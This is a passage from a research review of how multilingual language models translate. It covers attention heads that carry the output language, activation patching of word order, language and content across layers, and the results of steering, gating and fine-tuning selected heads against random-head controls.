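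The groups also used different measures. Brinton and colleagues report the correct answer's margin over the strongest wrong answer, while Laiyk and colleagues report accuracy, so a loss that appears in the first study might not appear in the second. Suppose a model's margins on four questions are 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, and an intervention lowers each by 0.2. The average margin falls from 0.70 to 0.50, but accuracy stays at 75 per cent because three of the four answers are still right. Nobody has scored the two interventions on the same model with the same measure.

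A third and perhaps the most important difference is what the heads do. The heads that Laiyk and colleagues studied carry the instruction to translate, which has no use in a science quiz. The heads that Brinton and colleagues studied bring the content of an earlier sentence to the place where the model is writing, which is useful for many tasks besides translation.

But the heads that carry instructions may not be specific to translation either. Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that contribute most to function vectors in general, and performance fell on all the tasks that require more than exact copying, including synonyms and antonyms. Their explanation is that a model can't perform a task without knowing what the task is. The same heads may write one vector when the examples are translations and another when they are antonyms, in which case the vectors would be specific to a task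 but the heads would not.

### When to call a head task-specific

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* defines a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially harms one task but does little harm to unrelated ones. It finds such heads for mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing in six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing five of them lowers average accuracy on general benchmarks by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The study doesn't test translation. It also excludes "universal heads", whose removal harms several tasks, before counting task-specific ones, so the selectivity it reports depends partly on this filter.

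Even a universal head can look specific if the tests are badly chosen. Removing head 29 of layer 1 in Llama 3.1 8B lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics and 38 on general benchmarks, but does not lower them on rhyming and swearing. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, removing a single head lowers MMLU scores to the level of guessing but barely changes scores on other general benchmarks. That head seems to serve knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. A researcher who checked translation heads only against MMLU might mistake help with this format for help with knowledge. The risk is smaller for Brinton and colleagues' Llama results, because the study found no such heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

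Model size may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* suggests that each head performs more functions in larger models, while the compressed-sensing study finds that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads for each skill. Both could be true, since a model can rely on a head for mathematics and still use it for other things. Brinton and colleagues studied only models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and caution that their results may not hold for larger or smaller ones.

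Two other results are weak evidence on this question. Zhang and colleagues trained only the heads they identified as crucial for translation, which left the model's general scores unchanged. Training the same number of parameters in random components also left the scores unchanged, so the result shows that this training did little harm to general ability, not that the heads serve only translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads that help with several problems in different languages, but all of those problems are part of translating.

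A claim that a component is "task-specific" therefore needs to state what was removed, which other tasks were checked, and how they were scored. The translation vector of Laiyk and colleagues is specific when judged by accuracy on 11 benchmarks. The heads of Brinton and colleagues are selective when judged by their effect on the right translation, but apparently shared with other tasks when judged by their effect on quiz margins. Whether the translation heads of Lasnier and colleagues are task-specific is still an open question. These heads carry an instruction, so the evidence from Feucht and colleagues suggests that their equivalence vectors would prove specific and the heads would not. Researchers could test this by removing first the vectors and then the heads from Gemma 3 12B, and scoring both versions on the same questions by margin and by accuracy.

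## Word order, output language and word meaning across layers

Removing or steering heads requires choosing the heads first. Activation patching needs no list of heads if the experimenter copies the whole residual stream at one position and layer, rather than one head's output, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The experimenter then checks which properties of the first prompt appear in the second prompt's output. The copied state contains everything the earlier layers wrote at that position, so the test shows what information is present there by that layer, but not which component wrote it.

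### Output language before the word

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contains five worked examples of single-word translation, followed by a word to translate. In their illustration, one prompt translates "book" from German into Italian and the other translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. They measured the probability of each word in each output language, counting every token that could begin a valid translation, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

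| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Language | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon") | Chinese | Lemon |
| 12–16 | limone | Italian | Lemon |
| 17–31 | libro | Italian | Book |

Up to layer 11, the state at the last position holds nothing specific to the translation. When Dumas and colleagues copied in the state from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages, the model still answered correctly. From layer 12, the state carries the output language but not yet the word. Copying it into the second prompt therefore switches the answer to Italian, while the later layers still get the word from the second prompt's text. From layer 17, the state carries both the language and the word.

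This is the order in which information reaches the last position. The model represents the meaning of "book" earlier, at the position of that word. When Dumas and colleagues instead replaced the state at the word's position, from a given layer onwards, the model output the Chinese for "book". This worked for any starting layer up to 15, after which the word's meaning has already reached the last position. So the output language and the word can be changed separately.

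The model could still be storing "book" differently for each language and using a separate route for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, then

(1/5) Σ z(book, lᵢ) = z(book) + (1/5) Σ z(lᵢ)

and the concept survives the averaging. If the states had no common part, the average would be a muddle. In fact, the averaged state made the right Chinese word more likely than a state from a single language did. Averaging over five sets of examples for the same language pair brought no such gain. The result held in five other models, and the averaged states also let the model write definitions at least as good as those it wrote from an ordinary prompt.

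The states therefore share enough to translate a simple word. They may also have language-specific parts, since averaging would remove these without harming the translation. The words were all easy to picture, and Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The separation in time is also less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the answer with only the language changed is less likely than in Llama 2 7B.

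Feucht and colleagues produced the same two effects with groups of heads. The heads that copy whole words change the word but not the language, as the "child" example showed. The heads that contribute most to function vectors do the reverse. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama 2 7B translated the German word into English. But the two groups are not fully separate. In both Llama models they studied, the head that scores highest for copying whole words also scores highest for function vectors, by a large margin.

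### Whether the language always comes first

The order changes with the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) applies the method to prompts such as "France's capital is" and the Spanish for "The official language of France is". In the middle layers, copying the English state into the Spanish prompt can produce "París", the answer to the English prompt, but in Spanish. So the state contains the relation "capital of" before it contains the output language, and the answer appears last. XGLM and EuroLLM, which have one stack of layers, follow this order. In mT5, which reads the input with a separate stack, the relation and the language appear at about the same time.

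*Language Defaults Before Content* finds that the model first switches to English in general, then takes in the content of the sentence, and only later switches to another language. The researchers took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied the state from an unrelated sentence. At layer 16, both states switched the output to English equally well, so the state there carried the language but nothing measurable about the sentence. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching state rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated state stayed near chance at 0.26. Switches to languages other than English mostly came at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show the same order.

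This seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who found that Italian appeared in earlier layers than the word. One possible reason is that they scored only the start of a one-word answer, whereas the later study judged the language of a whole output after replacing a single state at the end of the prompt. The prompt still names the original language while the model generates every later token, which makes any switch hard to sustain, except perhaps to the default language. Most outputs also did not switch in the late layers. At best, 44 per cent changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12 per cent from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. The result at layer 24 may therefore reflect how hard these switches are more than when the model settles on a language.

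### Word order as a third property

Changing the output language often changes the word order too. *Separating Syntax from Language* builds three sets of short English expressions and their translations to test whether the two changes happen together.

| Dataset | Items | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 197 | Adjective first: Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Russian | Noun first: French, Italian, Vietnamese |
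| Subject, verb and object | 154 | Verb before object: Chinese, English, Russian | Object before verb: Japanese, Turkish |
| Modal verb ("has to sleep") | 31 | Modal first: Chinese, English, German | Main verb first: Turkish |

Each prompt has one worked example, a sentence to translate, and a partial translation that stops where the two output languages' word orders diverge. In one pair, the first prompt has "I saw the green car" and the French "J'ai vu la", and the second has "I saw the red chair" and the Dutch "Ik zag de". The researchers copied the state from the Dutch prompt into the French one. The next word can take its language, word order and content from either prompt, so there are eight possible words. The last column shows when each was most likely in Llama 3 8B.

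| Next word | Language | Word order | Content | Layer of the copied state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voiture ("car") | French | Noun first | Green car | Before 14 |
| verte ("green") | French | Adjective first | Green car | 14–16 |
| groene ("green") | Dutch | Adjective first | Green car | 17–18 |
| rode ("red") | Dutch | Adjective first | Red chair | From 19 |
| auto ("car") | Dutch | Noun first | Green car | None |
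| chaise ("chair") | French | Noun first | Red chair | None |
| rouge ("red") | French | Adjective first | Red chair | None |
| stoel ("chair") | Dutch | Noun first | Red chair | None |

Copying in the Dutch state before layer 14 has no effect, and the model continues with the noun "voiture", as French requires. At layer 14 the model instead writes "verte", a French adjective where French would put the noun. The copied state specifies that an adjective comes next, but not which adjective or in which language, so the later layers get "green" and French from the original prompt. By layer 17 the state also sets the language to Dutch, and the same adjective comes out as "groene". From layer 19 it determines the adjective too, and the model writes "rode" ("red"), although the sentence it is translating mentions nothing red.

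### How general the order is

The researchers repeated the test with many language pairs in Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and a balanced mix of training languages. The table gives the largest rise in the probability of each kind of word, with the layer in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Word order only | Word order and language | Word order, language and content |
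|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Noun phrase | Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| Noun phrase | Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| Subject, verb, object | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| Subject, verb, object | Aya Expanse | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| Subject, verb, object | Llama 3 | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
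| Modal verb | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| Modal verb | Aya Expanse | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| Modal verb | Llama 3 | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

In eight of the nine rows, word order peaks first, then language, then content. The exception is Llama 3 on subject, verb and object, where word order and language both peak at layer 14.

The count of eight overstates the result because it includes two mGPT rows where the effect of word order alone rounds to zero, and a peak of zero has no meaningful layer. Even in the other rows, that effect is at most 0.10. The modal-verb averages also hide a difference between directions. When the copied state came from a Turkish prompt, the effect was 0.12 in Aya Expanse and 0.10 in Llama 3, but when it came from an English, German or Chinese prompt, it was 0.00 in both models. All three columns cover only words in the copied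 prompt's order, so the table can't show how often the language changed before the word order, as would have happened if the French prompt had continued with "auto".

The test on natural text used only 27 sentences from FLORES-200, which the researchers consider too few for firm conclusions. The largest change for word order alone was 0.09 in Aya Expanse, 0.04 in Llama 3 and −0.04 in mGPT. In Llama 3, it again peaked at the same layer as language.

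### English words in the target language's order

The middle layers also produce English words. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90 per cent English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower", and only the last layers decoded to 花. In the 70B model, no language stood out through layer 40, English led from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten layers.

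Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model first translates into English, because most of each middle-layer vector points in directions that have little bearing on the next token, and these can hold information that the logit lens misses.

The word-order study supports this reading. When Llama 3 translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, its middle layers favour "apple" over "red". When it translates from French into German, they favour "red". The words are English, but they come in the order of the target language. A model that composed a full English sentence and then translated it would put "red" first both times. In mGPT, no English words appear.

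How English the middle layers look also depends on how they are read. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same vectors in several ways across up to 12 models. The plain logit lens gave English far more weight than a tuned lens, which first learns to convert a middle-layer vector into the form the last layer uses. It also gave English far more weight than a method that compares each vector with the typical vectors for text in each language. The English bias was also weaker in models trained on a broader mix of languages. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so they could not say which probe is right. Copying states avoids this problem because it measures what the model writes.

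### Heads that affect word order

In each model, the switch in word order happens mainly at one layer: 11 in mGPT, 14 in Llama 3 and 15 in Aya Expanse. The researchers replaced the heads of that layer one at a time and calculated

R(h, t) = p(t | head h replaced) / average of p(t | head replaced) over the layer's heads

where t is one of the eight possible words. In Llama 3, head 25 of layer 14 (H14.25) raises every word that has the copied prompt's order, and in Aya Expanse head 0 of layer 15 (H15.0) does the same. Their ratios reach 3 to 5, with only a weak pull towards the copied prompt's language. In mGPT the effect is spread over several heads. The strongest two, H11.2 and H11.7, have ratios of about 1.44 and 1.27, and H11.2 also pulls on the language. A high ratio can go with a tiny effect. If one head raises "verte" to 0.020 and the average head leaves it at 0.005, the ratio is 4.

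To test whether these heads respond to the language or only to its word order, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average output when translating into another language. When the target language was French, for example, the replacement might come from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun before the adjective, or from German, which puts the adjective first. The balance between noun and adjective shifted more when the two languages' word orders differed, while the balance between languages hardly changed. The shifts were small, as expected from a single head. The pattern was weaker in Aya Expanse and disappeared in both Aya Expanse and Llama 3 when the target language was German.

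However, the average outputs of these heads do not cluster by word order. By contrast, the top target-language head that Lasnier and colleagues examined writes similar vectors when the target languages match. The word-order researchers conclude that their heads act on word order without representing it in one form across languages. But a shared signal could be too small for this comparison to detect. If each output had 1 unit along a common "adjective first" direction and 5 units along a direction specific to its language, two languages with the same order would have a cosine similarity of only 1/26, or about 0.04. A fairer test would first subtract each language's own part, if that part could be estimated.

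### When the language fixes the word order

In all three datasets, as the researchers acknowledge, the language completely determines the word order, so no prompt asks for Dutch with the noun first. A single "Dutch" signal that grew stronger from layer to layer could therefore produce the same sequence. At layer 14 it might be strong enough to favour an adjective but too weak to replace French vocabulary, and by layer 17 strong enough for both. The Vietnamese comparison is the best evidence against this, because a head that carried only the language should disturb French as much with a Vietnamese average as with a German one. But the comparison covers only one head per model, and its effects are small.

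A better test would vary word order within one language. French allows this because a few common adjectives come before the noun, as in "la petite voiture" ("the small car"). The researchers left such adjectives out. Copying a state from a French prompt about a small chair into a French prompt about a green car would change the expected word order without changing the language.

*Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the structure of a sentence in one language affects which structure a model prefers in another. English and Dutch both allow two orders, as in "The chef gives the swimmer a hat" and "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer". Nearly all of the seven models tested gave an English sentence with the second order a higher probability after a Dutch sentence with the same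 order than after a Dutch sentence with the first. From German to English, only one model showed a significant effect. A preference for a structure can therefore carry over from one language to another, so it can't simply be part of the choice of language. These experiments measured only the models' output, so they don't show at which layer the preference arises.

### The parts of an output language

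Script is another part of the output language that can vary separately. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the two versions of a sentence share no tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features that such pairs activate in five Gemma 3 models. The average Jaccard index was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within one script gave about 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than changing the words did. The sample was only 30 sets of sentences, and overlap doesn't show that the model uses the shared features. *RomanLens* (2025) found that when Gemma 2 9B translates from French into Malayalam or Tamil, the target words become readable one or two layers earlier if it writes them in Latin letters than in the native script.

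"Output language" therefore includes at least vocabulary, word order and script, and a model may set them at different layers. Splitting heads into target-language heads and translation heads is one useful division among several. The language corruption used by Lasnier and colleagues changes all these parts together, so a head that carried only word order could rank as a target-language head if word order mattered at the position they scored. Checking where H14.25 falls in their ranking would be useful, but they did not run their search on Llama 3 8B.

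## Correcting wrong-language output and training only selected heads

Researchers have tried to improve models by switching off, strengthening or training the attention heads they located, or by changing which tokens those heads attend to. An improvement alone doesn't show that the search found the right heads, because the same change to other heads might have worked just as well. The usual check is to make the same change to randomly chosen heads, but not every study did this.

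### Switching off English heads

Mistral 7B often summarises foreign-language news articles in English, even when the instruction is in the language of the article. To stop this, Liu and colleagues switched off heads that rank high for English on their LAHIS score, which estimates how much a head helps the model predict text in a given language. They switched off 5 per cent of the English heads for Spanish and Vietnamese articles and 1 per cent for the other languages. These are presumably percentages of all the model's heads, taken from the top of the English ranking, or about 51 and 10 heads. They tested 100 articles per language and identified the language of each summary with fastText.

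| Language of the article | English heads off | Right language, before | Right language, after | BERTScore, before | BERTScore, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5% | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 5% | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 1% | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 1% | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

Even with a perfect score on 100 articles, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Japanese had almost no failures to correct, so the evidence comes from the other four languages.

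The change of language could account for the whole gain in BERTScore, so the gain doesn't show that the summaries got better. BERTScore compares each summary with a reference in the language of the article, so an English summary scores low however good it is. Liu and colleagues left Mistral out of their test of language-general heads for this reason. Suppose the Vietnamese summaries were as good before the intervention as after it. They made up 35 per cent of the outputs and so contributed 0.35 × 80.3 = 28.1 points to the original average of 50.2. The English summaries must then have averaged 22.1/0.65 = 34. The same calculation gives 23 to 28 for Spanish, Hindi and Thai, which are plausible scores for summaries in the wrong language.

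Liu and colleagues don't describe a control that removes random heads in this test. Removing random heads seems unlikely to turn English summaries into Thai ones, so the missing control matters less here than it would for a general improvement. A more useful control would remove the same number of heads that rank high for a language other than English. They also set the share of heads separately for each language. If they chose the shares by looking at the same 100 articles, the perfect scores are somewhat inflated.

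The model also needs these heads for English text, so a system would have to switch them back on whenever the answer should be in English.

### Steering compared with asking

Instead of removing heads, one can add a signal for the right language, as Lasnier and colleagues did to produce translations without an instruction. Asking for the language is simpler still. Chou and colleagues compared this kind of steering with asking on 500 English prompts. They steered the base version of Gemma 2 9B by raising a single sparse-autoencoder feature, and gave the instruction-tuned version the same prompts with "Please generate in Chinese", or another language, in front.

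They also measured how similar each output was in meaning to the English prompt, and gave outputs in the wrong language a similarity of zero. The last two rows show the average similarity for outputs in the right language alone, which is the overall average divided by the share of outputs in the right language.

| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, steering | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
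| Right language, asking | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity when the language is right, steering | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Similarity when the language is right, asking | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Steering controls the language more reliably, while outputs that follow the request stay closer to the prompt. Closer isn't necessarily better, since the task was to continue a text rather than translate it. Two ordinary English outputs for the same prompt have a similarity of only 0.456. The instruction-tuned model may score higher because it repeats more of the prompt. "Please generate in Chinese" is a vague request, and a clearer one might have closed much of the gap in language accuracy.

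### Choosing between passages that disagree

A system that searches documents before answering may find passages in different languages that contradict each other. The prompts in which Liu and colleagues gave Alice different occupations in two languages imitate this. The models more often answered from the second passage, perhaps because it was closer to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the heads for the first passage's language, or switching off those for the second's, raised the share of answers that matched the first passage by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share that matched the second by 12.

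This test also lacks a random-head control, which matters more here because any disturbance that weakens a model's preference for one answer will tend to help the alternative. Suppose a model follows the second passage 70 per cent of the time and the first 30 per cent. An intervention that made it choose at random would raise the first passage's share by 20 percentage points without favouring any language. The researchers tried multiplying the heads' outputs by 0, 2, 3 or 5, and they report the strength with the largest effect. Strengthening the heads for the second passage's language would be a good check, because it should push the model towards the answer it already produces more often, which a disturbance alone would not do.

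### Training a gate for each head

A model can also learn how strongly to use each head. Liu and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each of the top 2 per cent of heads for a language and trained only these gates, which are 20 numbers in Aya 23 8B and 14 in Llama 3.2 3B. Training on 200 questions about short passages took about 30 seconds, and they tested on 800 others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five languages per model.

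| Model | No gates | Gates on random heads | Gates on the top heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 55.3 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 29.0 |

Gates on the top heads beat gates on random heads in all 15 combinations of model and language, so the location matters here. The average gain was 5.4 points with the top heads and 1.4 with random heads. Random heads sometimes gave a much larger gain than their average. On English questions, for example, Mistral gained 15.3 points with gates on the top heads and 7.9 with gates on random ones.

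A gate can only rescale a head's output. Most heads have little effect on the answer, so gates on random heads can do little, and gates on heads chosen by any method that finds influential ones should do better. The trained gates also included the language-general heads, which Liu and colleagues had excluded when they tested language-specific heads. The gain may therefore come from heads that matter in every language. Training gates on the top Chinese heads and testing them on Greek questions would show how much of the gain depends on the language.

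### Fine-tuning translation heads

Fine-tuning a head changes its parameters, so the head can learn to write something new. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the final version of a study of word translation, reports that training under 5 per cent of a model's parameters improves translation and preserves the model's general abilities. The detailed figures below come from the preprint and may differ from those in the final version, which uses a refined form of path patching to find the components.

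The preprint compares three ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on human translations. One trains all 6.7 billion parameters, one trains 270 million in the components that matter most for translating words, and one trains 270 million in random components. The table gives BLEU scores, and its last column shows the gain from training random components as a share of the gain from training the located ones.

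| Direction | Before training | All parameters | Located components | Random components | Random share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 | 23% |
| German–English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Russian–English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 46% |
| English–Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 | 69% |
| English–German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 66% |
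| English–Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 | 41% |

Training only the located components matches or beats training the whole model in every direction except English–German, where it is 0.3 points behind. It also beats training random components in all six directions. But training random components still achieves between a quarter and two thirds of the gain, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on locating the right components.

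Part of that improvement may come from writing in the right language. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B answered nearly half of Wang and colleagues' English–German prompts in the wrong language. Training almost any small set of parameters might teach a model to stay in German, while improving its wording might require training the located ones. Reporting language accuracy alongside BLEU would show whether this is the case.

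For Chinese to English, the preprint also varies the number of trained heads. BLEU is 18.7 with 8 heads, 20.0 with 16, and 20.4 with 32, which matches training every parameter. It reaches 21.3 with 64 heads and does not improve further with up to 160. The 64 heads contain 134 million parameters, half the number listed for the located components in the main comparison, so the two experiments may not have trained the same components. Also training all the networks that process each position separately raises BLEU slightly, to 22.5, but lowers accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to 42.8.

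Heads chosen for English–Chinese also worked for other languages. Fine-tuning them raised English–Czech from 4.4 to 20.8 BLEU, against 20.2 for training the whole model. This fits the finding that much the same heads matter in every translation direction. But fine-tuning randomly chosen components reached 15.8, so about 70 per cent of the gain can be achieved without selecting those heads.

Training fewer parameters, no matter which ones, is also about twice as fast as full fine-tuning and avoids the loss of general knowledge that full fine-tuning causes. Full fine-tuning on translation out of English lowers MMLU accuracy to 40.2.

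### Changing where a head looks

Some translation errors come from an attention head that gives little weight to the relevant word. To translate "it" in "The dog was tired. It slept" into German, the model has to use the first sentence, because the pronoun is "er" for a dog ("Hund" is masculine) but "sie" for a cat ("Katze" is feminine).

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* tests what happens when a head is forced to look at the right word. A head computes its attention weights from a score for each earlier token. To give the n tokens of interest a total weight of C, the researchers replace their scores with

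s̃ = log [ C / (n(1 − C)) · Σ exp(s_k) ]

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Those tokens keep their scores, so they share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. If a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.1, "was" 0.3 and "tired" 0.6, setting C to 0.99 for "dog" leaves 0.0033 for "was" and 0.0067 for "tired".

The main test checks whether a model gives the correct German pronoun a higher probability than the wrong ones. EuroLLM 1.7B does so 83.1 per cent of the time. Forcing the attention of one head at a time raised this accuracy by 2.6 to 3.6 points in the four best-studied cases. The researchers then trained the parameters that determine where these heads attend, to build the change into the model. This raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points and lowered BLEU on 10,000 subtitle sentences by 0.02 to 0.51 from its original 21.4.

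The researchers forced attention for every combination of head and word relation in their smaller models, which is a more thorough comparison than drawing heads at random. Some of the heads that already attended most strongly to the relevant word were useless targets for this intervention. Someone choosing heads by attention strength would have picked head 9 of layer 14 in EuroLLM, which attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one. Varying this weight from 0.01 to 0.99 made no significant difference to accuracy, probably because other heads supply the same information.

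The researchers found better targets by using gradients to estimate how a change in each attention weight would affect the choice of pronoun. The results depended heavily on which quantity they took the gradient of. They scored each ranking of heads by average precision, which is 1 when all the useful heads come first and close to 0 when they are scattered among thousands of others. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a gradient based only on the probability of the right pronoun scored 0.005, while one that compared the right pronoun with the wrong ones scored 0.536.

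### Whether the right place to look is the right place to intervene

Earlier research on facts had found the same mismatch between what a part of a model does and what changing it achieves. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing, a form of activation patching that finds where a model recalls a fact, mostly doesn't show which layer to edit to change that fact. Once the researchers knew which layer had been edited, the tracing result explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in how well the edit worked. Editing five layers instead of one didn't strengthen this link. The link was strongest for a kind of edit that, like tracing, uses noisy input.

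Similarly, Chou and colleagues steered the output language well in layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, although no single head dominates the language features there. An intervention can therefore succeed in a layer whose heads contribute little to the property it changes.

#### When random heads work as well

Comparisons with random heads can be misleading. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 heads. They first used an existing method that finds the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then pushes those outputs towards the average for true answers. This worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads.

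They then replaced the fixed push with a trained one. The residual stream after a layer becomes

r + (a · o) W b

where o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the output projection, and a and b are trained. The vector b decides what the edit writes, and it can be nonzero only for the chosen heads. The product a · o sets the strength for each input. Training made true answers more likely relative to false ones.

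Training the edit at the 16 located heads worked about as well as training it across all the model's heads, but training it at random heads often worked just as well. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and each of five was enough on its own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The edit writes only through the chosen heads, but it isn't completely local because a · o reads every head in the layer.

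Wang and Veitch suggest that the located heads may have done better in the first comparison because the same recorded outputs were used to choose the heads and to compute the push. A head whose outputs hardly distinguish true answers from false ones could also yield a noisy push. Lasnier and colleagues likewise use average outputs both to find heads and to build steering vectors. If adding the averages of random heads produced no translation, that would show that these averages lack the right signal, but a trained vector might still produce a translation through the same heads. Their removal test is better evidence about which heads the model normally uses, because it adds no new signal.

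#### Heads that move during training

A further difficulty is that fine-tuning can change which components matter. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located 800 parameter matrices that mattered for a task in Mistral 7B and trained only those. On arithmetic, this gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but training 800 random matrices, with the same mix from attention and other networks, worked about as well.

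The researchers suggest that the search finds the components that matter before training, while training may rely on others that the method has frozen. Attention components changed most. The networks that process each position separately changed less, which may explain why locating components seems to work better for editing knowledge. When the researchers trained Mistral to forget an ability, located components beat random ones only slightly, by 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 for biology knowledge and by 0.003 for completing repeated patterns, a skill that depends mainly on attention.

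Translation depends heavily on attention heads, so this account predicts that locating them should bring little benefit. Yet in the preprint's comparison, the located components outperformed random ones in all six translation directions. One possible reason is that largely the same heads were important in Llama 2 7B before and after it was fine-tuned on example translations. The model could already translate, and training may have strengthened the heads it was using instead of making it use new ones.

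Searching again after training avoids the problem, and on arithmetic Chen and colleagues got clearly better results by training the components found in a model that they had already fine-tuned. But this requires a full round of fine-tuning just to decide what to fine-tune. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later importance of a component from a very short training run, on 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the usual learning rate. Their estimate is

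E(final) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where E(θ) is the component's importance now, Δθ is the change in the parameters during the short run, and S is the rate at which importance changes with the parameters. K extends the short run to the length of full training. Nobody knows the right K in advance, so they average the estimate over ten values. They report that this guides the fine-tuning of Mistral 7B better than existing searches do, and that its advantage over simply searching the briefly trained model grows as the task gets harder. Wolof would be a natural test for translation, because Gemma 3 12B writes it badly and its current heads may be a poor guide to the ones that training would need.
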